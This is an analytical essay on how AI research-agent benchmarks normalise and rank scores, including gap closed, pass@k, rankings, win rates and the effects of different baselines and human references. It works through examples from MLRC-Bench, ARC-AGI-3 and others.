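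| Level | What the run achieved |
|---|---|
| L1 | No valid output on the development or the test data |
| L2 | Valid output on the development data, but no valid test submission |
| L3 | Valid output on both, always below the baseline |
| L4 | Better than the baseline on the development data, worse on the test data |
| L5 | Better than the baseline on the test data, by less than 5% of the gap |
| L6 | Between 5% and 50% of the gap closed |
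| L7 | Between 50% and 100% of the gap closed |
| L8 | Better than the top human, with a novel idea that the agent made work |

The lower half of the ladder distinguishes kinds of failure that gap closed does not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −94.7% on unlearning, the worst result in the benchmark, is at L4. The method beat the baseline on the small pictures that the agent could test against but failed on faces, which suggests that it didn't transfer. An L3 result, by contrast, means that the agent never found an improvement. On LLM merging, o3-mini is at L3 because it took the median of the models' parameters where the baseline took the mean, and the median was slightly worse.

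Zhang and colleagues define success as reaching L6, the 5% threshold, or higher. They publish the highest level that each of seven configurations reached on each task, and 17 of the 49 entries are at L6, with none above it (own count). They write that agents got past L5 only on rainfall and trigger recovery, but their table also lists four configurations at L6 on unlearning.

A success threshold ignores how far a result is above or below it. GPT-4o closed 47.5% of the gap on rainfall and gemini-exp-1206 closed 5.6% on unlearning, yet both results are rated L6, which counts as success. On LLM merging, gemini-exp-1206 closed 5.0% after rounding, only about 0.6 points less than on unlearning. That result is rated L5 and doesn't count as success, presumably because the exact figure is just under the 5% threshold.

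The threshold also depends on both the baseline and the top human score, because it is a share of the gap between them. If the top human score on a task goes up, a run that used to pass may fail. A threshold at the baseline, like the one in ResearchGym, doesn't depend on the human score and is easier to interpret. But it counts a gain too small to matter as a success, and may count a lucky one too.

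### How often does one of k attempts succeed?

When a benchmark runs an agent several times on a task, its developers can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers run n attempts, count c successes and estimate the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains at least one of them:

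$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeded in two of eight attempts, its pass@1 would be 25% and its pass@8 would be 100%. Its pass@4 would be 1 − 15/70, or about 79%, because 15 of the 70 possible choices of four attempts contain only failures.

The pass@k curve shows how much repeated attempts help. An agent with a low pass@1 and a high pass@8 can be useful to a laboratory that can run it eight times and check the results, but nearly useless to one that can run it only once. The main figure in MLRC-Bench, the gap closed by the best of eight attempts, measures how good the best result was, but not how many of the other seven were any good.

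Zhang and colleagues used pass@k to study how an agent should spend a fixed budget of attempts. They took four ideas per task from the literature-reading agent Chain-of-Ideas and had GPT-4o attempt each idea eight times. Success rates did not differ significantly between spending eight attempts on one idea, four on each of two ideas, and two on each of four. Zhang and colleagues suspect that further attempts add little once the agent has a good idea. The success threshold may also contribute to this, since a later attempt that improves a 6% result to 40% does not change pass@k.

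### Did human ideas help GPT-4o?

The choice between gap closed and pass rates can reverse a conclusion. With human ideas, GPT-4o's mean gap closed fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, the lowest of the three conditions. But its pass@k rose more than it did with ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, and was the highest of the three.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | With human ideas | Best attempt closes 5% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
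| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | In both conditions |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | 8.8 | In both conditions |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | Only with human ideas |
| Product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | In neither |
| Temporal action localisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | In neither |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | In neither |
| Meta-learning | −4.9 | −4.9 | In neither |

Part of the explanation is in the table. The loss on rainfall lowered the mean but not the pass rate, because 12.3% is still a pass. The gain on unlearning took the agent across the pass threshold. The number of tasks on which its best attempt passed therefore rose from two to three (own count), while the mean fell by almost two points.

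The rest comes from how many attempts each figure reflects. The percentages in the table describe the best of eight attempts, while pass@k uses all eight. For example, without ideas, one rainfall attempt might close 47.5% of the gap and the other seven close nothing. With ideas, five attempts might close about 12% and three close nothing. (The best values are real; the other attempts are invented.) The best result falls by three-quarters, but pass@1 rises from 12.5% to 62.5% and pass@4 from 50% to 100%. Human ideas could have this effect if they steer the agent away from both failures and lucky finds. Zhang and colleagues publish pass@k as curves without exact values, so it's hard to work out how much each explanation contributes.

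This also explains how their paper can conclude both that extra ideas do not reliably improve the agent's best result and that good ideas, especially human ones, significantly raise its success rate, which is how often it gets past 5%.

Something similar happened in ResearchGym, where Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the central idea in the withheld paper, without code or settings. The five tasks consist of 39 subtasks, mostly different data sets or settings for the same method. With the hint, the agent produced valid results on an average of 56% of a task's subtasks, compared with 27% without it. In materials science its ratio rose to 0.83, far above the 0.49 of its best run without the hint. Yet no hinted run beat the baseline on the main subtask of any task (own comparison of the published ratios). The hint therefore looks very helpful if the threshold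 is a valid result, but worthless if the threshold is beating the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas holds the agent back more than finding them does, which fits both results. The comparison is rough, though, because they seem to have made only one hinted run per task.

### Rankings and changes of scale

A ranking places the agent in a field of competitors. If the others have raw scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and higher is better, the agent's rank is one plus the number of competitors above it:

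$$r = 1 + \#\{i : x_i > a\}$$

Suppose the organisers replace every score x by f(x), where f is any strictly increasing function. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the same competitors are above the agent and r stays the same. Gap closed is invariant only under changes of the form cx + d.

The fraction of the gap an agent closes can depend on which metric a competition chooses, even when the metrics rank results in the same order. Forecasting contests, for example, may report either the mean squared error or its square root. Suppose the baseline's root mean squared error is 10, the agent's is 8 and the best human's is 4. The agent has closed 2/6 of the gap, or 33%. If the contest reports mean squared error instead, the same predictions score 100, 64 and 16, and the agent has closed 36/84 of the gap, or 43%.

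Ranking agents doesn't require deciding how much a given gain is worth. Defenders of rankings can also argue that people immediately understand a place in a contest, without having to learn what the baseline was.

MLE-bench, a collection of 75 competitions from the website Kaggle, awards agents bronze, silver and gold medals by comparing their results with the original leaderboards under Kaggle's own rules. The usual headline figure is the share of competitions in which the agent earns any medal, so it combines a ranking with a pass rate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The FM Agent*, reported that a system from the Chinese company Baidu earned medals in 43.56% of the competitions, which they described as four percentage points above the previous best. This is Baidu's own figure from October 2025 and may no longer be the record.

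The performance needed for a medal varies between contests. Under the rules MLE-bench adopted, bronze goes to the top 40% of entrants in contests with fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. A medal rate is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on other kinds of research problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried ML-Master, which they describe as the leading system on MLE-bench, and it did poorly on their tasks.

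### Why a rank depends on who enters

The most serious objection to rankings is that an agent's rank can change while the agent and the best human result both stay the same. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, provide a good case for studying this. They held a ten-day data science competition in October 2025 with 17 challenges from six industries, and 29 teams took part. For a team that came in place r among n teams on a challenge, the score is

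$$q = \frac{n+1-r}{n}$$

The winner gets 1, the last team gets 1/n, and a team that submits nothing gets 0. Luo and colleagues average these scores within each industry and then across the six industries.

In a hypothetical challenge with 20 entrants, an agent in fifth place scores 16/20 by rank, or 0.80. If 20 beginners join and all finish below it, the agent scores 36/40, or 0.90. If five experts join instead and finish between the agent and the winner, it scores 16/25, or 0.64. The rank score changes because it depends on every entrant. The agent closes the same share of the gap in all three cases, because the winner is the only other entrant who affects that share, and neither the top score nor the baseline has changed.

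After the competition, Luo and colleagues added several AI systems to the results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.458 and would have come 10th. GPT-4o, a much older model that got only one chance to write a program for each challenge, scored 0.183 and would have come 14th. The median team scored 0.156.

That median is surprisingly low. If every team had entered every challenge, the average score would have been slightly over 0.5, because the scores in each challenge are evenly spaced between 1/n and 1. The formula therefore implies that many teams skipped challenges and received zeros for them. The AI systems attempted all 17 challenges. Some of the teams they beat may have been weaker at data science, and others may only have had less time, but the overall rank doesn't distinguish between them.

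The human teams could also use any AI tools they liked and submit up to 100 times per challenge over the ten days, while Claude Code had ten minutes per challenge and no human help. Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI still outperform AI alone, and the best team's 0.860 supports this for the conditions they tested. Because the conditions were so unequal, Claude Code's 10th place is weak evidence about how it compares with unaided people, and could understate or overstate its ability.

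Ranks also don't show the distances between competitors. Four of the inserted systems, with overall scores from 0.325 to 0.415, would each have come 11th, because no team had a score in that range. Within a single challenge, a tiny improvement can move an agent up several places where many teams have similar scores, and a large one may not change its rank.

### Win rates between agents

Some benchmarks rank agents against each other without comparing them to humans. *FML-bench* does this with a pairwise win rate. For each task and each pair of agents, the agent with the better raw test score wins, and a tie counts as a win for neither. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins across all opponents and tasks.

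All six agents in the comparison use the same model, GPT-5.4, so that differences come from how each agent searches for improvements. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of experiments, has the highest win rate at 58.5%. Autoresearch, a much simpler program that keeps a change only if it improves the result, follows at 57.4%. The two are in the same order on the benchmark's normalized improvement, at 0.193 and 0.192. The agreement is useful because the two measures have different weaknesses. A few very large gains can dominate an average improvement but count as only a few wins. The normalized improvement also records every loss against the baseline as 0, while the win rate still distinguishes a small loss from a large one.

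A win rate doesn't show how an agent compares with the baseline or with people. If all six agents had made every solution worse, one of them would still have had the highest win rate.

The choice of opponents can even reverse the order of two agents. In an invented benchmark with three tasks, agent A beats agent B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Two more agents, C and D, are then added. Both finish behind A and B on the first two tasks. On the third, B finishes first, C and D come next, and A finishes last. A has now won 6 of its 9 comparisons, which is still 67%, but B has won 7 of 9, or 78%, and ranks first, although A beats B on two of the three tasks. Adding C and D does not change the fraction of the gap that A or B closes on any task.

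## How the choice of baseline changes the score

Gap closed depends on who wrote the baseline, though not on who else enters the competition. Organisers provide starter code for teams to build on, and some organisers put more work into it than others.

### The formula for a new baseline

Suppose somebody replaces the baseline, which has raw score b, with a better one that has raw score b′. The top human score h and the agent's score a stay the same. The new baseline closes a fraction c of the old gap:

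$$c = \frac{b'-b}{h-b}$$

An agent that used to close a fraction g of the gap now closes

$$g' = \frac{a-b'}{h-b'} = \frac{(a-b)-(b'-b)}{(h-b)-(b'-b)} = \frac{g-c}{1-c}$$

where the last step divides the top and bottom by h − b. Subtracting both sides from 1 makes the effect easier to see:

$$1-g' = \frac{1-g}{1-c}$$

The quantity 1 − g is the agent's remaining distance to the top human, as a share of the gap. If the new baseline is stronger than the old one but still below the top human, c is between 0 and 1, so dividing by 1 − c magnifies any remaining distance. Scores below 1 therefore fall, a score of exactly 1 stays the same, and scores above 1 rise. With c = 0.2, scores of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 become −0.25, 0.375, 0.875 and 1.25.

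A better baseline lowers scores most for agents near the bottom of the scale. For each percentage point of the gap that the better baseline closes, an agent near 0 loses about one point, while an agent at 90% loses about a tenth of a point. Most of the results that Zhang and colleagues published are within a few points of 0, so the choice of baseline has a large effect on them.

The order of the agents on a single task doesn't change. For two agents with scores g₁ and g₂,

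$$g_1'-g_2' = \frac{g_1-g_2}{1-c}$$

and the right-hand side has the same sign as g₁ − g₂ whenever c is below 1. A stronger baseline only spreads the agents further apart. A weaker one makes c negative, which raises all scores below 1 and moves the agents closer together.

### A better baseline for backdoor trigger recovery

The baseline for backdoor trigger recovery is GCG, a published technique for constructing text that gets a language model to misbehave. Zhang and colleagues found this baseline to be little better than guessing.

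Nobody seems to have published results with a stronger baseline, but the formula gives the scores that the same solutions would have received. The last two columns are own arithmetic:

| Model | Published baseline | If a new baseline closed 10% of the gap | If a new baseline closed 20% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.9% | 33.2% | 24.9% |
| gemini-exp-1206 | 12.9% | 3.2% | −8.9% |
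| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 1.7% | −10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.4% | −12.0% |
| o3-mini | 6.2% | −4.2% | −17.3% |

All five models beat the published baseline, GCG, and pass the 5% threshold for success. If the baseline were instead a fifth of the way from GCG's score to the best human's, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would beat it or pass the threshold. That baseline would have a raw score 2.2 times GCG's, still far below the best human's, which was 7.2 times GCG's. Changing this one baseline would also lower gemini-exp-1206's mean over all seven tasks from 9.3% to 6.2%.

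An agent's score falls to 0 if the baseline is replaced with one that performs as well as the agent. Gemini-exp-1206 closed 12.9% of the gap, so it would score 0 against a new baseline that closed 12.9% of the original gap.

Differences between baselines also make it hard to compare one agent's results on two tasks. Gemini-exp-1206 scored 12.9% on trigger recovery and 5.6% on machine unlearning, but the trigger scale starts close to random guessing, while the unlearning baseline already reaches more than half of the best human's raw score. If the unlearning scale started at a raw score of 0, gemini-exp-1206 would score 64% (own calculation). A raw score of 0 isn't quite equivalent to random guessing, since a method can get it by ruining the model, but much of the difference between the two published percentages could still come from the starting points.

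### How a new baseline can reorder the averages

Once a benchmark averages over several tasks, a new baseline on one of them can change which agent comes first. Take two invented agents and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Task 2 with c = 0.2 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.300 | −0.125 | 0.188 |
| Agent B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.188 | 0.194 |

A leads by 0.30 on the first task and B by 0.25 on the second, so A has the higher mean. The new baseline divides the difference on the second task by 0.8, which increases B's lead there to 0.3125 and gives B the higher mean. In general, replacing a baseline multiplies the differences between agents on that task by 1/(1 − c), which unintentionally gives the task more weight in the comparison.

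The same thing could happen with the published results. Llama 3.1 405B has a higher mean than GPT-4o, 6.3% against 5.4%, but GPT-4o did better on rainfall prediction, with 47.5% against 31.5%. Suppose the organisers had used a solution available online as the rainfall baseline, such as a variant of U-Net (a standard neural network for images), and that solution had closed 30% of the original gap. GPT-4o's rainfall score would then be 25.0% and Llama's 2.1%, and GPT-4o would have the slightly higher mean, 2.2% against 2.1% (own arithmetic). The 30% is an assumption, but a plausible one, since four of the five models closed at least 25% of the gap on this task.

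### Using the worst agent as the zero point

A benchmark without starter code needs another zero point. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst valid score that any agent achieved on the task in any run. The researchers tested 14 model-scaffold combinations, with at least ten runs per task, and counted failed runs as 0.

This prevents any tested agent from scoring below 0, so one disastrous run, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −94.7% on unlearning, can't cancel out several good ones.

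The drawback is that a new entrant can change the other agents' scores. In an invented example that leaves out the logarithm AIRS-Bench applies to scores, the worst agent on a task gets 20% of the answers right, a second agent gets 60% and the best published result is 90%. The second agent has closed 40 of the 70 points between the baseline and the best result, or 57%. If a new agent then gets every answer wrong, the baseline drops to 0%, so the second agent has closed 60 of 90 points and its score rises to 67%. In the formula, c is −0.29 here.

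The worst score can also be much worse than guessing. *AIRA_2* (2026), which presents a later research agent, lists both raw and normalized results on the AIRS-Bench tasks, and together these imply the zero point. On WinoGrande, a test in which the model decides which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, the implied worst accuracy is about 19%, whereas guessing would get about half of the answers right. The low accuracy probably comes from a mistake in the labels or the output format, and that one faulty submission sets the zero point for the task. A program that flipped a coin would score about 0.28 on this scale, where 1 is the best published result (own arithmetic, with the logarithm included).

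When failed runs count as 0 and the benchmark averages over repeated runs, a lower worst score can even change the order of agents on a single task, because the scores of valid runs go up while those of failed runs stay at 0. Suppose one agent scores 0.40 in every run, while a second scores 0.84 in half of its runs and crashes in the other half. Their averages are 0.40 and 0.42. A new agent then scores below the old worst score by a quarter of the old gap, so c is −0.25. The first agent's average rises to 0.52 and the second's only to 0.44. The earlier proof that the order can't change applies only when every score moves with the baseline.

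This matters for AIRS-Bench because only 55.1% of submissions were valid on average. The same would happen in any benchmark that gives failures a fixed score and then changes its baseline. *NatureBench*, which scores failures as −1, also reports each agent's median and mean over valid results alone, so readers can see how much of a low score comes from failures.

The shifting zero point also makes results from different papers harder to compare. The best agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested averaged about 0.40. Six months later, *AI Research Preference Models* reported 0.684 for a newer model in a similar scaffold, without the paper's own additions. The newer model and an improved procedure for choosing solutions probably account for much of the increase. But the two averages are comparable only if both papers used the same worst scores, and a definition that refers to "all agents" doesn't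 guarantee this. A benchmark can avoid the problem by fixing and publishing the worst scores at its release. Agents that do worse would then get negative scores.

### Dividing by the metric's full range

FML-bench also starts from a fixed baseline, but it divides the agent's gain by the metric's full range instead of the gap to the best human. The two measures can differ a lot when the best human is only slightly better than the baseline. Suppose the baseline reaches an accuracy of 0.60, the best human 0.65 and the agent 0.64. Then

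$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{0.64-0.60}{0.65-0.60} = 80\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FML-bench score} = \frac{0.64-0.60}{1-0} = 4\%$$

The first figure shows that the agent achieved most of the improvement that people had. The second shows that four more answers in every hundred are now correct, which may matter more to somebody who wants to use the method. But the second figure could make a near-record result on a mature problem look like a failure.

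A stronger baseline also affects the two measures differently. If no agent falls below the new baseline, every agent's FML-bench score drops by the same amount, (b′ − b)/R, where R is the metric's range. The differences between agents stay the same, so the task gets no extra weight in an average. In the example, raising the baseline to 0.62 lowers the agent's score from 4% to 2%, while the gap it closes falls from 80% to 67%. For an agent close to the human score, gap closed therefore changes proportionally less.

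The baseline still determines how high an FML-bench score can go. On FML-bench's unlearning task, which differs from MLRC-Bench's, the six agents average between 0.79 and 0.97. Scores that high are possible only if the baseline is near the bottom of the range. On one of the image classification tasks, no agent averages more than 0.014. The unlearning task accounts for more than a quarter of The AI Scientist v2's total over 18 tasks (own arithmetic).

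Because losses count as 0, the score doesn't distinguish a round that matched the baseline from one that fell far below it. On a causal inference task, The AI Scientist v2 has a mean of 0.040 over three rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.068. One round with a gain of about 0.12 and two rounds at 0 would produce these figures (own arithmetic), and those two rounds could have matched the baseline or done much worse.

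A fixed baseline keeps scores stable when the set of agents changes. For example, *FML-bench* first compared six agents and then added a seventh, AdaptiveSearch. The AI Scientist v2's mean improvement stayed at 0.193 and Autoresearch's at 0.192. Their win rates, which depend on the opponents, fell from 58.5% and 57.4% to 56.2% each, so the difference in win rate disappeared. Under the AIRS-Bench rule, the means could have changed too if AdaptiveSearch had scored low enough.

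### When the baseline beats the upper reference

The formula for g′ applies only when c is below 1. At c = 1, the new baseline equals the upper reference, so the gap is zero and the score is undefined. Above 1, the denominator is negative, so better results get lower scores.

The baseline has exceeded the top score with performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure from research on weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) asked the weak teacher each question in several wordings and trained the strong model only on the half of the questions where the teacher's answers were most consistent. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, their teacher, Mistral 7B, reached 0.894 accuracy, while the strong model, Llama 3 8B, reached only 0.891 when trained on correct labels. They treat PGR as invalid in this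 case and leave the table cells blank.

The formula would have given absurd results (own arithmetic):

| Student | Accuracy | PGR by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of the teacher's labels | 0.866 | 933% |
| Trained on the consistent half | 0.900 | −200% |

The student with the lower accuracy would get a very large positive score, and the one that beat both references would get a negative score. Dividing by the absolute value of the gap, as some Atari researchers do, would put the students in the right order, at −933% and 200%. But a student that matched the upper reference would then score −100% instead of 100%.

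A strong baseline can cause trouble well before it reaches the upper reference. Guo and Yang also trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems with labels from two teachers. With correct labels, the model solved 12.6% of the problems.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8% | 7.4% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 10.5% | −106.5% |

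The second student solved more problems than the first but has a far lower score. On the first teacher's scale, it would have closed about 69% of the gap. But Mistral had already covered 85% of the distance between Llama 2 and the upper reference, so c is 0.85 and the formula turns 69% into roughly −107% (own arithmetic; the rounded accuracies give a slightly different figure). Both scores are correct, because the student is much better than Llama 2 but worse than its own teacher.

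The scale reverses if the baseline beats the top human score. No MLRC-Bench task is close to this, but the risk is greater in benchmarks built from research papers. In ResearchGym, for example, a baseline only one point better would reverse the scale on the materials science task.

### Weather forecasts and physics courses

Meteorologists have long used the same construction to judge forecasts. A skill score measures how far a forecast has moved from a reference forecast towards a perfect one:

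$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{forecast's score}-\text{reference's score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{reference's score}}$$

Two common references are climatology, the long-term average for the place and time of year, and persistence, which assumes that the weather stays as it is. Suppose the average squared error is 10 for climatology, 8 for persistence and 6 for the forecast. The skill is 40% relative to climatology but only 25% relative to persistence. Persistence closes 20% of the gap between climatology and a perfect forecast, so the formula for a new baseline with c = 0.2 gives the same 25%. Persistence tends to be hard to beat over the next few hours and easy to beat two weeks ahead, so the choice of reference matters most when researchers compare forecasts with different lead times. A skill score means almost nothing unless its reference is stated, and the same is true of a percentage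 of the gap closed and its baseline.

Physics teachers use a similar measure, the normalized gain, to compare courses. Students take the same test before and after a course, and the gain is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{100\%-\text{score before}}$$

Here each class's starting score is its baseline. A class that goes from 20% to 60% and one that goes from 60% to 80% both have a gain of 50%, although the first learned the answers to twice as many questions and the second still scores higher at the end. Small changes near the top of the scale have large effects, so a drop from 95% to 90% gives a gain of −100%. PGR has the same property because its baseline depends on the weak teacher, whereas all agents in MLRC-Bench are measured from the same baseline on a given task.

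### What a fixed, published baseline guarantees

The main defence of gap closed is that all agents start from the same code, which scores 0. A weak baseline therefore helps every agent and can't change their order on any one task. A score of 0 also has a practical meaning, that the agent hasn't improved on the code it was given, which it would lose if the zero were set at the worst agent's score.

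A fixed baseline also lets other people repeat the measurement on the same scale. The Inspect Evals version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares each run with stored constants for the baseline and the top human. There, GPT-4o's best result on LLM merging was 1.4% above the baseline, or 2.0% of the gap, exactly as in the original experiment. For the other five tasks in the rerun, the two percentages published for each task imply nearly the same distance between the baseline and the top human as in the original (own arithmetic). Differences between the two sets of results therefore come from the runs rather than the scale.

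This works only if the stored number matches the starter code's real score, and the meta-learning results raise some doubt about that. Six of the seven configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested got exactly the same result, −4.9% of the gap. Possibly all six submitted the same code, perhaps the starter code itself, and it scored slightly below the official figure on the test machine. In that case those six agents should be at 0, and gemini-exp-1206's −1.1% should be 3.6%, an improvement instead of a loss (own arithmetic). The published figures can't settle this, but running the unmodified starter code alongside the agents would, and it would add little work compared with eight attempts by each agent.

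The defence applies to comparisons between agents on one task. It doesn't show whether closing 9.3% of the gap is a small or large achievement, because the same solutions would have received a different percentage with a different baseline. It also doesn't establish how much each task should count in an average.

Benchmark developers could deal with much of this by publishing the score of a second baseline for each task, such as a standard method tuned with the same computing budget as the agents. Readers could then compute c and convert every result. For trigger recovery, the second baseline would show whether agents had found something new about hidden triggers or had only done better than a method close to guessing.

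## How the choice of human reference changes the score

The top human score fixes the other end of the scale, and replacing it has a simpler effect than replacing the baseline. Suppose a new top human score h′ takes the place of h, and let t be the new gap as a multiple of the old one:

$$t = \frac{h'-b}{h-b} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad g' = \frac{a-b}{h'-b} = \frac{g}{t}$$

Raising the human reference divides every agent's score on the task by the same number. If the gap between the baseline and the reference grows by half, a score of 30% becomes 20%. Scores of 0 stay at 0, negative scores stay negative, and the order of the agents doesn't change. But the differences between agents shrink, so the task counts for less in an average across tasks.

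The top human score, h, depends partly on the problem and partly on how many people worked on it, for how long and with what equipment.

### The best of a large field

The top human score is the maximum of a field, and another entrant can raise a maximum but never lower it. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the competitors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the baseline lies at its mean. The expected best of n competitors, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

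$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. An agent one standard deviation above the mean closes 1/mₙ of the gap to the expected best (own calculations):

| Competitors | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gap closed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 177% |
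| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 31% |

In all four rows, the agent is better than about 84% of the people who might enter. It looks superhuman when compared with the better of two people, but closes less than a third of the gap when compared with the best of 1,000.

The unlearning competition had 1,121 teams, which puts it near the bottom of the table. Suppose another task came from a workshop contest with 20 teams (an invented figure). An agent with the same relative standing among the entrants in both would close 54% of the gap on the workshop task and about 31% on unlearning. A run must close 5% of the gap to count as successful. In this model, that takes a gain of 0.08 standard deviations against ten competitors and twice that against 1,000.

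In a real competition, unlike in the model, the baseline may well be below the average entry. If it is one standard deviation below the mean, the agent closes 79%, 57% and 47% of the gap for 10, 100 and 1,000 competitors, so the effect of the number of competitors is smaller but still large. Real entries also aren't independent, because teams borrow from the same papers and from each other. A thousand entrants who make small changes to the starter code may raise the top score less than five specialists would.

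Luck also raises the top score. If a method's result varies from one test to the next, the winner of a large contest probably had a lucky result as well as a good method, so h somewhat overstates how good the method is. The agents also benefit from luck because only the best of their eight attempts counts, but their benefit should be smaller, since h is the best of 1,121 scores.

Using a fixed quantile of the leaderboard as the reference, such as the medal cut-off, would largely avoid the dependence on field size. But it would lose the main advantage of using the top human score, that 100% means matching the best human result in the contest.

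### Twelve weeks and five hours

The unlearning competition lasted 81 days, while an agent in MLRC-Bench gets eight attempts of 5 hours each, or 40 hours in total. These figures exaggerate the difference in working time, since most competitors presumably worked on the contest only part-time. Someone who spent five hours a week on it would have put in about 58 hours. An agent also writes code much faster than a person.

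But an agent can't make a training run finish sooner. The benchmark's overview table lists a half-hour limit for an unlearning method, so an agent can run at most ten full-length tests in five hours. On meta-learning, an agent whose method used all of its permitted three and a half hours could test it only once. This may partly explain why none of the agents beat the baseline on that task.

Team size probably mattered less than one might expect. Triantafillou and colleagues count 1,338 participants in the 1,121 teams, so at least 904 teams, or 81%, had only one member (own arithmetic). The winning team could still have been large. The competition recorded 1,923 submissions, fewer than two per team.

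Hardware is harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran the unlearning agents on a single Tesla V100, a graphics processor from 2017. The competition's organisers limited each submitted method's runtime to roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. This limit makes the final methods comparable, but it doesn't restrict how much computing power a team uses to develop one.

Agents can draw on work published after the human competitors finished. Triantafillou and colleagues published an analysis of the top solutions from the 2023 unlearning competition in June 2024, so a model trained after that may have it in its training data. If a benchmark keeps its old human scores, the agents' advantage grows with every new generation of models.

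These differences don't all favour the same side, and nobody has measured their combined effect on MLRC-Bench. An agent with a low score could therefore be worse than most competent researchers, or better than most of them would be after five hours.

### Two people with four hours each

One way to make the comparison fairer is to recruit people and give them conditions close to the agent's. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, did this for seven tasks in which an agent has to build a working AI system for a simulated business customer. Two people, neither of them an author of the task, attempted each one. They had a soft limit of four hours, while the agent had three. The agent's figures are averages over three successful builds with Claude Opus 4.8:

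| System to build | Weaker person | Stronger person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide decks | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answers from customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

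The agent beats the weaker person on four tasks and ties on a fifth. It beats the average of the two people on three tasks, and the stronger person only on slide decks (my own count).

The baseline is an unusable system, which scores 0 in this benchmark. On customer calls, the agent closes 142% of the gap between that baseline and the weaker person's score, about 107% of the gap to the average and 86% of the gap to the stronger person's score. There were only two people per task, so a third could easily change any of these figures.

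The people could also use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent, so the reference is a person working with AI. That is realistic for 2026, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with a person working alone. The agent's average also leaves out failed builds, which makes its figures look better than those of a typical attempt.

### The median player in ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark can also compare agents with a typical person instead of the best one. The ARC Prize Foundation does this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions, where the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. For each level the agent completes, the foundation divides the human reference's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result. A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0.

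When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize excluded the top player to filter out outliers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level on which an early choice, made before the player could know better, could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best player's result there still partly reflected a lucky guess. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the median player replaced the second-best as the reference on April 14.

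In a hypothetical level, five people finish in 10, 14, 20, 30 and 45 actions, and an agent needs 40. The agent scores 6% against the best player, 12% against the second-best and 25% against the median. In practice, the foundation found that the new reference and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, takes the median only over participants who completed a level, using the slower of the middle two if their number is even. In one of the public games, two of twelve participants completed every level. The reference for its last level is therefore the slower of those two, although the median participant never got that far. Over the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, completed the whole game (own count). momom2, a commenter on an internet forum, objects that choosing the reference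 from successful players guarantees high human scores. The objection is fair if someone takes 100% to be the average person's result, which would be considerably lower. The foundation itself claims that at least two people completed every game.

The reference also comes from different people on different levels, so a total of 100% need not match any one person's performance. The same is true of MLRC-Bench. To average 100%, an agent would have to do as well overall as seven separate winners in fields from rainfall forecasting to language-model security, which probably no human team could do.

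MLRC-Bench could not use the median competitor as its human reference in the way ARC-AGI-3 does. In the normal model above, the baseline lies at the mean, which is also the median, so the gap to the median competitor would be zero and the score undefined. A real contest could come close to this if many teams submitted the starter code with minor changes. A median works in ARC-AGI-3 because the scale starts at failure rather than at a working solution.

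### Atari testers and world records

Atari research shows what happens when the human reference is weak. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists 0.1 points for random play in *Boxing* and 12.1 for the professional tester. The game ends in a knockout at 100 points, which on the human-normalized scale is

$$\frac{100-0.1}{12.1-0.1} = \frac{99.9}{12.0} \approx 833\%$$

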